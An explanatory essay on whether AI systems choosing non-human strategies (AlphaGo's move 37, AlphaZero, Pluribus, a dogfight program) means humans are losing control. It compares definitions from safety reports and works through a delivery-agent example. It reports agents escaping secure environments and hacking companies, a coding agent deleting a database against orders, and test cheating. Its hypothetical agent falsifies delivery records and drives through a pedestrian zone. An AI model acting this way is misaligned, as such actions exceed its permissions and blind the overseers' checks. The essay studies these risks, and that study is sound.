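# When AI systems choose strategies humans would not: is it a sign of losing control?

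## What counts as a choice no human would make, and what counts as losing control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes choose moves, plans or methods that no experienced person would, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did with a celebrated move in 2016. Some writers see such choices as an early sign that machines are escaping human control, while others see a capable program doing its job. The dispute is hard to judge because "no human would do that" and "losing control" each have several meanings.

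A strategy is a plan or rule that settles which action to take in each situation. It departs from human practice when skilled people in the same position would rarely or never choose it. This depends on people's habits, so it doesn't settle whether a choice also falls outside the authorised scope, meaning the set of actions that the responsible people have permitted. The debate often treats these two questions as one.

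### How training shapes what a system chooses

An objective is whatever developers train a system to achieve, or whatever a user tells it to achieve. A chess program's objective is to win. Developers seldom specify by hand how a modern system should achieve its objective. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, describes what developers do instead (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They build a network of simple processing units and let an algorithm adjust the strengths of the connections between them whenever the output falls short. Training methods differ in what counts as falling short.

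One way to train an AI system is on human examples. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, a model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, most of them made by people. A system that learns to predict text this way is a language model. Developers can then train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of medical scans. Both stages train the model to match the examples, which pulls it towards human habits. A choice that people never make hardly appears in the data, so the model gets no credit for it, however well it might have worked.

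Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, lacks that pull. The system acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, without anyone having to demonstrate it. For example, a route planner might earn its reward for parcels delivered on time. A route no driver has ever tried earns the same reward as the one every driver takes if both deliver the parcels on time, and if the untried route gets more of them there on time, training will favour it.

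The contrast is less clear in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the system's outputs and their judgements supply the reward. This trains the system towards what people approve of when they see it, which may differ from what they would have done themselves. For mathematics and computer code, developers often use a reward that a machine can check, such as whether the answer is correct, which does not restrict the method the system uses. Today's language models usually go through pre-training, then some mixture of the other methods. Many are then used as AI agents, which have tools such as a web browser and a memory, and take many steps towards a task without anyone approving each step.

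Bengio and colleagues also distinguish two ways an objective can miss the purpose behind it. In goal misspecification, developers or users state an objective that imperfectly reflects what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both faults can occur whether or not the behaviour looks strange to a person watching.

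### Three meanings of "no human would do that"

Sometimes "a choice no human would make" means an option that people rarely think of, rather than one they have rejected. They miss it because they were never taught it or don't have time to examine enough possibilities to find it. A skilled person who sees it for the first time may well want to try it.

The phrase can also mean that people have considered the option and rejected it as bad. In that case, either the system's choice or the human judgment is wrong, and the results over enough trials can show which.

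A choice no human would make can also be one that people regard as forbidden, whether by law, by an explicit instruction or by an understanding so common that nobody bothers to state it. It remains forbidden even if it works, and only people with authority over the rule can change that.

Unfamiliar and rejected options depart from what people usually do, whereas forbidden options depart from what is permitted. An option can do one without the other. People often break rules in familiar ways, such as the short cuts staff take when nobody is looking, and plenty of unfamiliar conduct breaks no rule.

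The two are connected, though. People usually have no rule against an option nobody has thought of, so a system that is good at finding unfamiliar options will sometimes find one that people would have prohibited had they thought of it. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely, because a prohibition affects such training only if breaking it reduces the system's reward. In these cases, it is unclear whether the option is allowed until someone in charge decides.

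### How high to set the bar for losing control

Bengio and colleagues set a very high threshold for loss of control. They define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems able to do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They treat the everyday case, in which a system does something its developer or user did not intend, as a reliability problem instead. Loss of control in their sense would require three things at once: capabilities great enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system the access to do so. They also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own influence declines.

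They judged that, by this standard, current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The report came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it predates several serious incidents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79* that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments, reached the internet and hacked into companies.

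The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, took up the OpenAI case that September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control today. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the February report. Both the evidence and the definition of loss of control changed between the two documents, so the second does not simply retract the first. The panel counts as loss of control any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and does not require that recovery be nearly impossible. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

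The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a similarly low bar. It refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows that some events count as loss of control under this wording but not under that of the International AI Safety Report. When an AI system cheats to get a high score on a test, its user has arguably failed to direct it reliably, which meets the European definition. The event does not meet the report's definition, because the user can easily take charge again. The playbook reaches the same conclusion about a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

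A stricter kind of precision comes from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents. It defines loss of control by what happens in the world and leaves the system's intentions out. Write $s_t$ for the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action taken, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ for the actions that the operator has authorised in that state. Control fails if at some moment

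- the action lies outside the authorised set, $a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$;
- it changes something that an outsider could observe, $\Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$; and
- no safeguard interrupts the change.

By this test, an agent has not escaped control if it only considers a forbidden action, or if a safeguard blocks its attempt. Auditors can apply the test from records, but somebody has to write down the set of authorised actions, and that set will not cover options nobody foresaw.

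A strange strategy alone does not count as loss of control under any of these definitions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reprints the full European wording, which lists sources of the risk such as deception, self-replication and resistance to goal modification, but not unfamiliar methods. The closest to an exception is the definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote. It covers systems that break their operators' rules or work beyond the intended scope, and also systems that behave "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", so unpredictable behavior counts only if it is also harmful.

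Stix and colleagues would replace the single threshold with three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They place the line between the first two at roughly 1.4 billion dollars of economic loss, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. The scale helps in deciding what deserves a national emergency plan. It is a weaker guide to control, because they used the same estimate of economic loss to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. An event that caused little economic loss would count as a deviation even if people had no control over the system.

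### Control as setting goals and reaching them

Most of these definitions describe loss of control without first defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably. The definition concerns people's ability to achieve their goals, and only indirectly their ability to make a machine do what they want.

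They derive four requirements from it, and a thermostat illustrates most of them. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change, as when someone chooses 20 degrees today and 18 tomorrow. Second, control requires a working loop that repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes, so a thermostat with a broken thermometer controls nothing. Third, the arrangement needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in its environment. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this, and so does one that measures the temperature once a year. Fourth, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, which matters much more for an organisation whose parts are people or AI agents than for a thermostat.

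Control in this sense comes in levels. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that wants its parcels to arrive cheaply and on time. The company assigns the routes and shapes its drivers' choices through constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for meeting a target, but it does not decide how a driver handles the truck or unloads the packages. It can still be firmly in control of its deliveries without controlling these details.

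Giving up control over the details may even be necessary. More freedom lets a subordinate handle more kinds of trouble, but it also leaves more room for goals to diverge. Rules that enforce alignment tend to limit what the subordinate can do. Chin and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that whoever is in charge has to keep adjusting. A firm that lets an AI system choose its own methods has deliberately given up control over the means. If a surprising method then serves the firm's ends, the surprise alone is not evidence that the firm has lost control over those ends too.

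Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". They also hold that people can lose some control through AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses human abilities), and that the potential for losing control in their sense has existed for a long time. This breadth makes their framework poor at warning of catastrophe, but much better at identifying which part of an arrangement has failed and for whom.

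### One instruction, three surprises

Suppose a delivery firm hands its work to an AI agent that chooses the routes, directs a fleet of driverless vans and keeps the delivery records. Each morning the manager gives it one instruction: deliver all parcels by six. On three separate days, she discovers that the agent has done something she thinks none of her old drivers would have done.

On Monday the vans leave town by the ring road, circle it and come back in from the far side. The route is longer and looks absurd on the map, but every road on it is open to vans and the last parcel arrives at half past five. The choice is unfamiliar, or perhaps rejected if a veteran driver once tried it and gave up. It meets the manager's goal, her records are accurate, and the vans will take the old route the next day if she orders it. If she dislikes the fuel bill, she had a second goal that she never mentioned,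 and she can add it now.

Suppose a delivery firm's AI route planner sends a van through a pedestrian zone. The drivers all knew this short cut but never took it, so the manager never thought to prohibit it. The parcels still arrive by six, but the firm also has the goal of obeying the law and injuring nobody. The planner's choice put that goal at risk, so alignment has failed. The manager can still correct the planner. She learns what happened from a complaint or the van's log, closes the zone on the planner's map, and the vans stay out. She lost control of one goal for an afternoon, though the people walking in the zone could fairly say they had no control at any point. If the vans had gone in again after she closed the zone, she would also have lost the ability to re-set goals, which would be far more serious.

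At six on Wednesday, the screen shows every parcel as delivered, but forty are still in the vans. Human couriers can easily think of falsifying the records, and they know it is forbidden. It endangers nobody, so it does less damage than Tuesday's drive, but it is the worst of the three choices for control. The manager believes her goal has been met when it has not, because the false records have disabled the sensing part of her control loop. She has no reason to send the vans out again or change the plan. She is surprised only when customers telephone, through a channel the planner does not write to.

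The other definitions divide the week in different places:

| Definition of loss of control | Odd route | Pedestrian zone | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Missing Boundary*: unauthorised action with an outside effect that nothing interrupts | No | Yes, if authorised routes exclude closed streets and no barrier stops the van | Yes |
| EU code of practice: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | No | Arguable | Arguable, like cheating on a test |
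| Bengio and colleagues: outside anyone's control, with recovery extremely costly or impossible | No | No | No |

It is still unclear whether Wednesday's false entries were an error. The UN panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A system may go wrong because it lacks knowledge, misunderstands a request or makes a random mistake, and greater competence often fixes that. The harder case is a capable system whose actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's, and greater competence can make that worse. The manager can check her records for the difference. If the false entries are scattered at random, she probably has a faulty scanner. If they fall only on parcels that were running late, they make it look as though the deadline was met, and a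 better planner might produce entries that are harder to catch.

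## How does a machine find a move no expert would play?

The best-known example is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it.

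### Move 37

AlphaGo won the first game. At move 37 of the second, it turned away from a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath a lone white one on the right. According to a *Wired* report quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016), the move might have made sense in another position, but nobody expected it in this one. The stone was on the fifth line from the edge, and players learn to be wary of pressing an opponent from that far out because it tends to give the opponent too much secure territory along the side.

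Wei's *Chasm of comprehension* recounts that one professional commentator called the move very strange and another thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said, "It's not a human move." Lee took 12 to 15 minutes to reply (accounts differ) and later lost the game.

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis calls the move decisive and writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But AlphaGo might have won without it, since Lee told reporters that he had not felt ahead at any point in the game, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

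After the match, Google reported that, based on its data, a human would have played move 37 about once in 10,000 times. This estimate comes from the part of AlphaGo that imitates people, which learned from games on an internet server. The players there were strong, but Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, describes them all as amateurs, so the estimate is a poor guide to what professionals like Lee would do. Still, it is so low that someone picking at random from the 325 or so empty points would have chosen that one about 30 times as often.

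Google also wrote that AlphaGo finds solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". Move 37 was partly a move that players had learned to reject and partly one that was unfamiliar to them. It was also a legal move in a game that AlphaGo had been given the goal of winning, so no one had forbidden it.

### How the search tries an unlikely move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on an average turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. Programmers also could not write down what makes a position good. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so learning from data was the only way forward.

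*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chose moves by combining two neural networks with a search. The paper covers the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, which DeepMind improved before the match in Seoul.

The policy network proposes moves by estimating, for every legal move, the probability that a person would choose it. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the human's next move, and it was right 57% of the time on games not used in training.

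The value network estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind first copied the policy network and improved the copy by self-play, which is reinforcement learning in which a system plays against versions of itself. The value network then learned to predict the winners of some 30 million games. In each game, the original policy network, which imitates human players, chose the first moves, then one move was picked completely at random, and the improved copy played the rest. The value network learned from the position just after the random move, so it was trained on many positions that followed a move no sensible player would make.

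The search brings the two networks together by running thousands of simulated continuations from the current position. In each one it walks down a tree of possible moves, and at every step it takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring. $P(a)$ is the move's probability from the policy network, $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to this move, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there by running the value network and by playing the game out quickly to the end. It averages the two results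 and uses the average to update $Q$ for every move along the path.

An unlikely move can earn a larger bonus than the favourite once the search has visited the favourite many times. Silver and colleagues list $c = 5$ for the Fan Hui match. Suppose the search has made 10,000 visits to a position, so that $\sqrt{N}$ is 100. If the favourite move has a probability of 0.4 and has received 6,000 of those visits, its bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 6,001, or about 0.033. An unvisited move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.05. If the two moves have the same $Q$, the search tries the unlikely one next.

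If the favourite's $Q$ is more than 0.017 higher, which is less than one percentage point in the chance of winning, the search does not try the unlikely move yet. But an unvisited move's bonus keeps growing as the search visits other moves, and at 40,000 visits it has doubled to 0.1.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so trying a move once isn't enough to get it played. The move's bonus halves to 0.025 after one visit and falls to 0.005 after nine. From then on, AlphaGo keeps simulating the move only if its results are better than the favourite's. A move that people almost never choose can therefore get the most visits only by doing well in many simulations.

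The figure of one in 10,000 measures how human move 37 looked, not how highly AlphaGo's search rated it. The policy network alone would almost never have played the move; AlphaGo played it because of the search.

DeepMind used a network trained to imitate human players to suggest moves for AlphaGo, even though it had a stronger network from self-play. Silver and colleagues tried both and found that AlphaGo played better with the human imitator. They write that this is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the single best one.

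Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. One of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, largely agrees with the engineer in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* and finds most of the program's parts familiar to her students. Lee's and the engineer's remarks are compatible, since Lee was talking about the move and the engineer about the procedure behind it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes much further, concluding from move 37 that such a machine is an agent and no longer a tool.

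Some independent evidence suggests that the move was good as well as odd. KataGo, a later and stronger program, analysed the game in 2019 and would have played the same move after one extra exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). But KataGo learned in a broadly similar way to AlphaGo, so the two programs could be making the same mistake.

### Learning with little or no help from people

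AlphaGo departed from human practice even though one of its components biased it towards human moves. DeepMind then removed that component in AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and nothing else. It has a single network, which produces both the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the result. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible (a further term, which keeps the connection strengths small, is left out):

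$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$$

The first part penalises wrong forecasts of the game's result $z$. The second pulls the move probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits the search gave each move. AlphaGo's policy network was trained to predict the move a human had played, whereas AlphaZero's network is trained to match the search, so an odd move that keeps doing well there becomes one of the network's first suggestions the next time.

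AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on games generated by 5,000 specialised chips. It then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish.

AlphaZero often rediscovered what centuries of human play had found to work. It found all 12 of the most common human chess openings by itself and played each of them frequently during training. A later study, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, worked out the value of each piece from the results of AlphaZero's games and roughly recovered the values that chess teachers give to beginners.

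The same study changed the rules of chess, one rule at a time, and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version. When pawns could also move sideways, 12% of all moves were sideways pawn moves, and AlphaZero often gave up a knight or a bishop for two pawns. That is normally a bad trade in ordinary chess, and a spectator who knew only ordinary chess would have thought it a blunder. It made sense here because the new rule made pawns more valuable.

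Self-play has also corrected human opinion in poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, published by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm in 2019, describes Pluribus, a program that plays no-limit Texas hold'em against five opponents. Pluribus learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, without any data from human games. After a simulated hand, it worked out what each of the other available actions would have earned, then became more likely to choose those that would have earned more. In one experiment, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals, five at a time, and came out clearly ahead.

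Pluribus often made donk bets, in which a player who only matched an opponent's bet in one round opens the next round by betting, rather than waiting for that opponent to act. Conventional wisdom holds that this is usually a mistake, but Pluribus did it far more often than professionals do. Most experts also advise against entering a hand by just matching the minimum bet. Pluribus experimented with this early in its training and gradually dropped it, so its strategy came to match the experts' advice on this point. It had no information about either piece of advice.

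In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat the other entrants and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Its speciality, which departed from pilots' usual tactics, was to fly head-on at its opponent and fire in the moments before the two aircraft passed.

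Human pilots know about this attack, but their training rules forbid it because two aircraft closing head-on can easily collide. Heron's program had learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a collision kills nobody, and the contest did not impose the training rule, so the program broke no rule by using the attack. The pilot had practised under the training rule throughout his career and had little experience of using the attack or defending against it. The program also received its opponent's exact position, which no real cockpit provides, so the score is weak evidence of how it would perform in real combat.

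The four systems departed from human practice for different reasons. Move 37 came from a part of the game that people seldom explored. Poker players had considered the donk bet but misjudged it. The sideways pawns were a sound response to a changed rule. In the dogfight, people had a good reason for their habit that the simulator left out. Only this last case would worry a safety engineer, because a program that used the same strategy in a training flight with people on board would be dangerous, even if it scored well.

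### Strange moves that were simply bad

All these departures worked, which is partly why people remember them. In the fourth game in Seoul, the surprising move came from Lee. AlphaGo was in a good position until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones near the centre. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and it lost the game. DeepMind's team later found that the policy network had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 78, the same as for move 37.

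The search formula may explain why AlphaGo was unprepared. AlphaGo uses the same formula to predict the opponent's replies, and it visits positions several moves ahead far less often than the position on the board. In a future position with only 100 visits, an untried reply with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 10, or 0.005. A favourite reply with a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.33. The search won't try the unlikely reply unless it has much more time. The formula that lets AlphaGo find surprising moves can therefore also make it miss an opponent's.

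AlphaGo's estimates were also wrong for several moves. Hassabis wrote during the game that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

Even professionals could not always tell whether one of AlphaGo's moves was a mistake or a discovery. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake, but Google wrote in its report that it "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won the game, but that doesn't settle the question, since a player can make a mistake and still win.

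Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match in 1997 to IBM's computer Deep Blue and said that he was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding. If a story that Wei repeats as legend is true, Kasparov mistook random moves for deep thought, because programming glitches had produced two of the moves that unsettled him.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that a very strong program can also make gross errors. They trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings well above human strength. The attacker was otherwise so weak at Go that human amateurs beat it easily.

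The attacker won with a trick that the researchers call a cyclic attack. It leads KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses many stones at once. Longer searches did not solve the problem, and the attack could beat KataGo even at ten million search visits per move. An amateur player on the research team learned the method and used it to beat a range of top programs without a computer's help.

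KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacker retrained against the repaired version of December 2023 won 65% of the games. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker trained by the researchers won 56% against the version of May 2024, even with KataGo making 65,536 visits per move. The repairs helped, since the original attack had won nearly every game. But KataGo, which no human can beat in a normal game, still lost more than half its games to these attackers, in positions that people find easy to handle correctly.

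Like move 37, KataGo's failure to rescue its ring is a choice no skilled human would make. The only way to tell which choice was good is to look at results, preferably against many kinds of opponent, because the attacker's strategy beat KataGo but lost to amateurs.

### What people did with the moves

Professionals began studying the new moves during the match in Seoul. After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon said that players were starting to rethink moves they had considered bad. DeepMind later released games that AlphaGo had played against itself. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a set of commentaries on these games, Fan has to assure readers that White's 20th move in one game is not a misprint.

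In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a modern Go program would choose in the same positions. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed more often from every sequence in the earlier records, and these novel moves were more often good than before.

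The quality scores have a weakness, because a program assigned them and a professional who simply memorised a program's recommended moves would score better. Memorisation explains the increase in novelty less easily, but players could also have copied their new moves from a program.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn the ideas behind the moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in 2025, they searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity associated with choosing one plan over another. They kept the patterns that helped a second network learn to play the same way and discarded those already common in human games. Then they gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the remaining patterns. The players solved some positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then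 tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, experts could learn from examples at least part of what made AlphaZero's play strange.

A match in July 2026 compared human and AI play without relying on a program's evaluation of human moves. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points. He won 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional of the highest rank, said that without ten years of training with AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human. Shin called it currently impossible to beat AI in an even game, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports,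 so he could predict the result of such a game but not the moves.

In the second game, KataGo opened with one of the long, intricate sequences that entered Go after AlphaGo's debut, in which a single mistake can ruin a player's position. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. By 2026 Shin, the world's best player, had learned a way of playing that no professional would have used ten years earlier.

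## Can people control a system whose moves they cannot predict?

DeepMind's engineers built AlphaGo but could not have predicted its moves, including move 37, just as Shin could not have predicted KataGo's in an even game. Some writers conclude that nobody can control such a system or be responsible for what it does.

### Why prediction seems necessary

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the idea that we hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

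Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts use reinforcement learning to reduce the average waiting time. They adapt to traffic, for example by waiting at the 34th floor during a week when it hosts a conference. One day they leave an executive stranded there for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that it could neither predict nor prevent this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since delivery. Matthias concludes that no one is responsible, and calls such cases the responsibility gap.

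Matthias doubts that better engineering would close the gap. A neural network stores what it has learned as connection strengths, so engineers can test the network from outside but cannot read what it has learned like a list of rules. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use will also make mistakes during that use. Supervision often fails too, either because the machine works too fast or because it has knowledge the person watching lacks. For example, Matthias mentions a program that detects lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, where requiring one to check each diagnosis would defeat its purpose.

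Part of this argument is weaker for a system that stops learning before anyone uses it. Developers can test the version people will use, whereas tests of the lifts go out of date as the lifts adapt. But developers still can't test every situation that will arise.

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which the thermostat illustrated earlier, leads to a similar worry without mentioning blame. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as an inequality:

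$$V(E) \geq V(D) - V(R) - K$$

$V(D)$ is the variety of the disturbances a regulator faces, $V(R)$ is the variety of its responses, and $K$ is the variety absorbed by passive buffers, such as a house's insulation. The variety left over in whatever the regulator is meant to hold steady, $V(E)$, is at least $V(D) - V(R) - K$. The subtraction works if variety is measured on a logarithmic scale, where doubling the number of possibilities adds one unit. Suppose 64 different disturbances can occur (6 units), the regulator has 8 responses (3 units) and there are no buffers. At least 3 units remain, so there will be at least 8 different outcomes instead of the one intended.

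If the disturbances are an AI system's choices and the regulator is a person, the person seems bound to fail. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, applies the law in this way. It cites the argument that a single audit is not enough to oversee a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, and practitioners' reports that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of such agents. It also cites a later theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. The theorem links control to prediction, because someone with no idea what a system will do next seems to have no model of it.

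Chin and colleagues add that the law concerns the responses a regulator will actually make, not all those it could make. A supervisor who can veto every action an agent proposes gains no control from her veto if she can't tell good proposals from bad ones and approves them all.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warn in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that people understand AI less and less. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, they consider this the greatest danger, rather than AI's growing power. They point to AI systems that design other AI systems in ways people can hardly follow, and to groups of AI systems whose communication may drift away from human language. They also warn that AI can learn people's fears and insecurities from their online behaviour, so it may come to understand people better even as their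 understanding of it declines. If this continues, they argue, powerful systems could move beyond human oversight.

### Predicting the result instead of the move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people can sometimes predict the outcome of a system's moves without being able to predict the moves. His essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, wherever in the city they start. To do so, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Similarly, he can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster, but not which moves Kasparov will make.

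Chess ratings put numbers on predictions of this kind. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is $D$ points above the opponent's has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. With equal ratings, $E$ is 0.5. A 400-point advantage makes the exponent −1, so $E$ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the stronger player might win 82 and draw 18, or win 91 and lose 9. An 800-point advantage gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A spectator who barely knows the rules can work this out from the ratings, and still has no idea what either player will do next.

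The rating formula predicts results without a theory of how anyone plays. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player, Mr Humman, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400. A woman in the grocery points out that he would need a rating of 2330. The formula does give a 40% chance to a player rated 70 points below his opponent. Mr Humman objects that one number can't capture a player's style, and she answers that it doesn't have to. Ratings work because, in practice, if one player usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third.

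The same reasoning answers part of the argument from Ashby's law. The law counts only differences that affect what the regulator is meant to hold steady. If a firm cares that deliveries are legal and arrive by six, all routes that meet both conditions count as one outcome, and nobody needs a separate response to each. A barrier that keeps vans out of a pedestrian zone works as one of Ashby's buffers, because it blocks every plan that goes through the zone, including plans nobody has imagined. A stop button can also serve as one response to many kinds of trouble, as long as someone presses it in time and stopping is safe.

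Safety engineers have worked this way for decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies one of their methods to AI. It treats control as keeping a system within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. This doesn't require predicting each action. The method also accounts for harm that occurs when every part works as designed. An AI system can do exactly what it was trained to do and still create a hazard because its designers left out a constraint.

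### What a forecast leaves out

People can predict a result without being able to control it. Shin's forecast that he would lose an even game was probably right, but it gave him no power to win one. If KataGo's expected score against a human is 0.99, the human's is 0.01. The passenger can rely on the driver only because the driver wants him to catch his flight. A driver who wanted him to miss it would use the same knowledge of the city to make sure he did, and the turns would look just as unfamiliar to the passenger.

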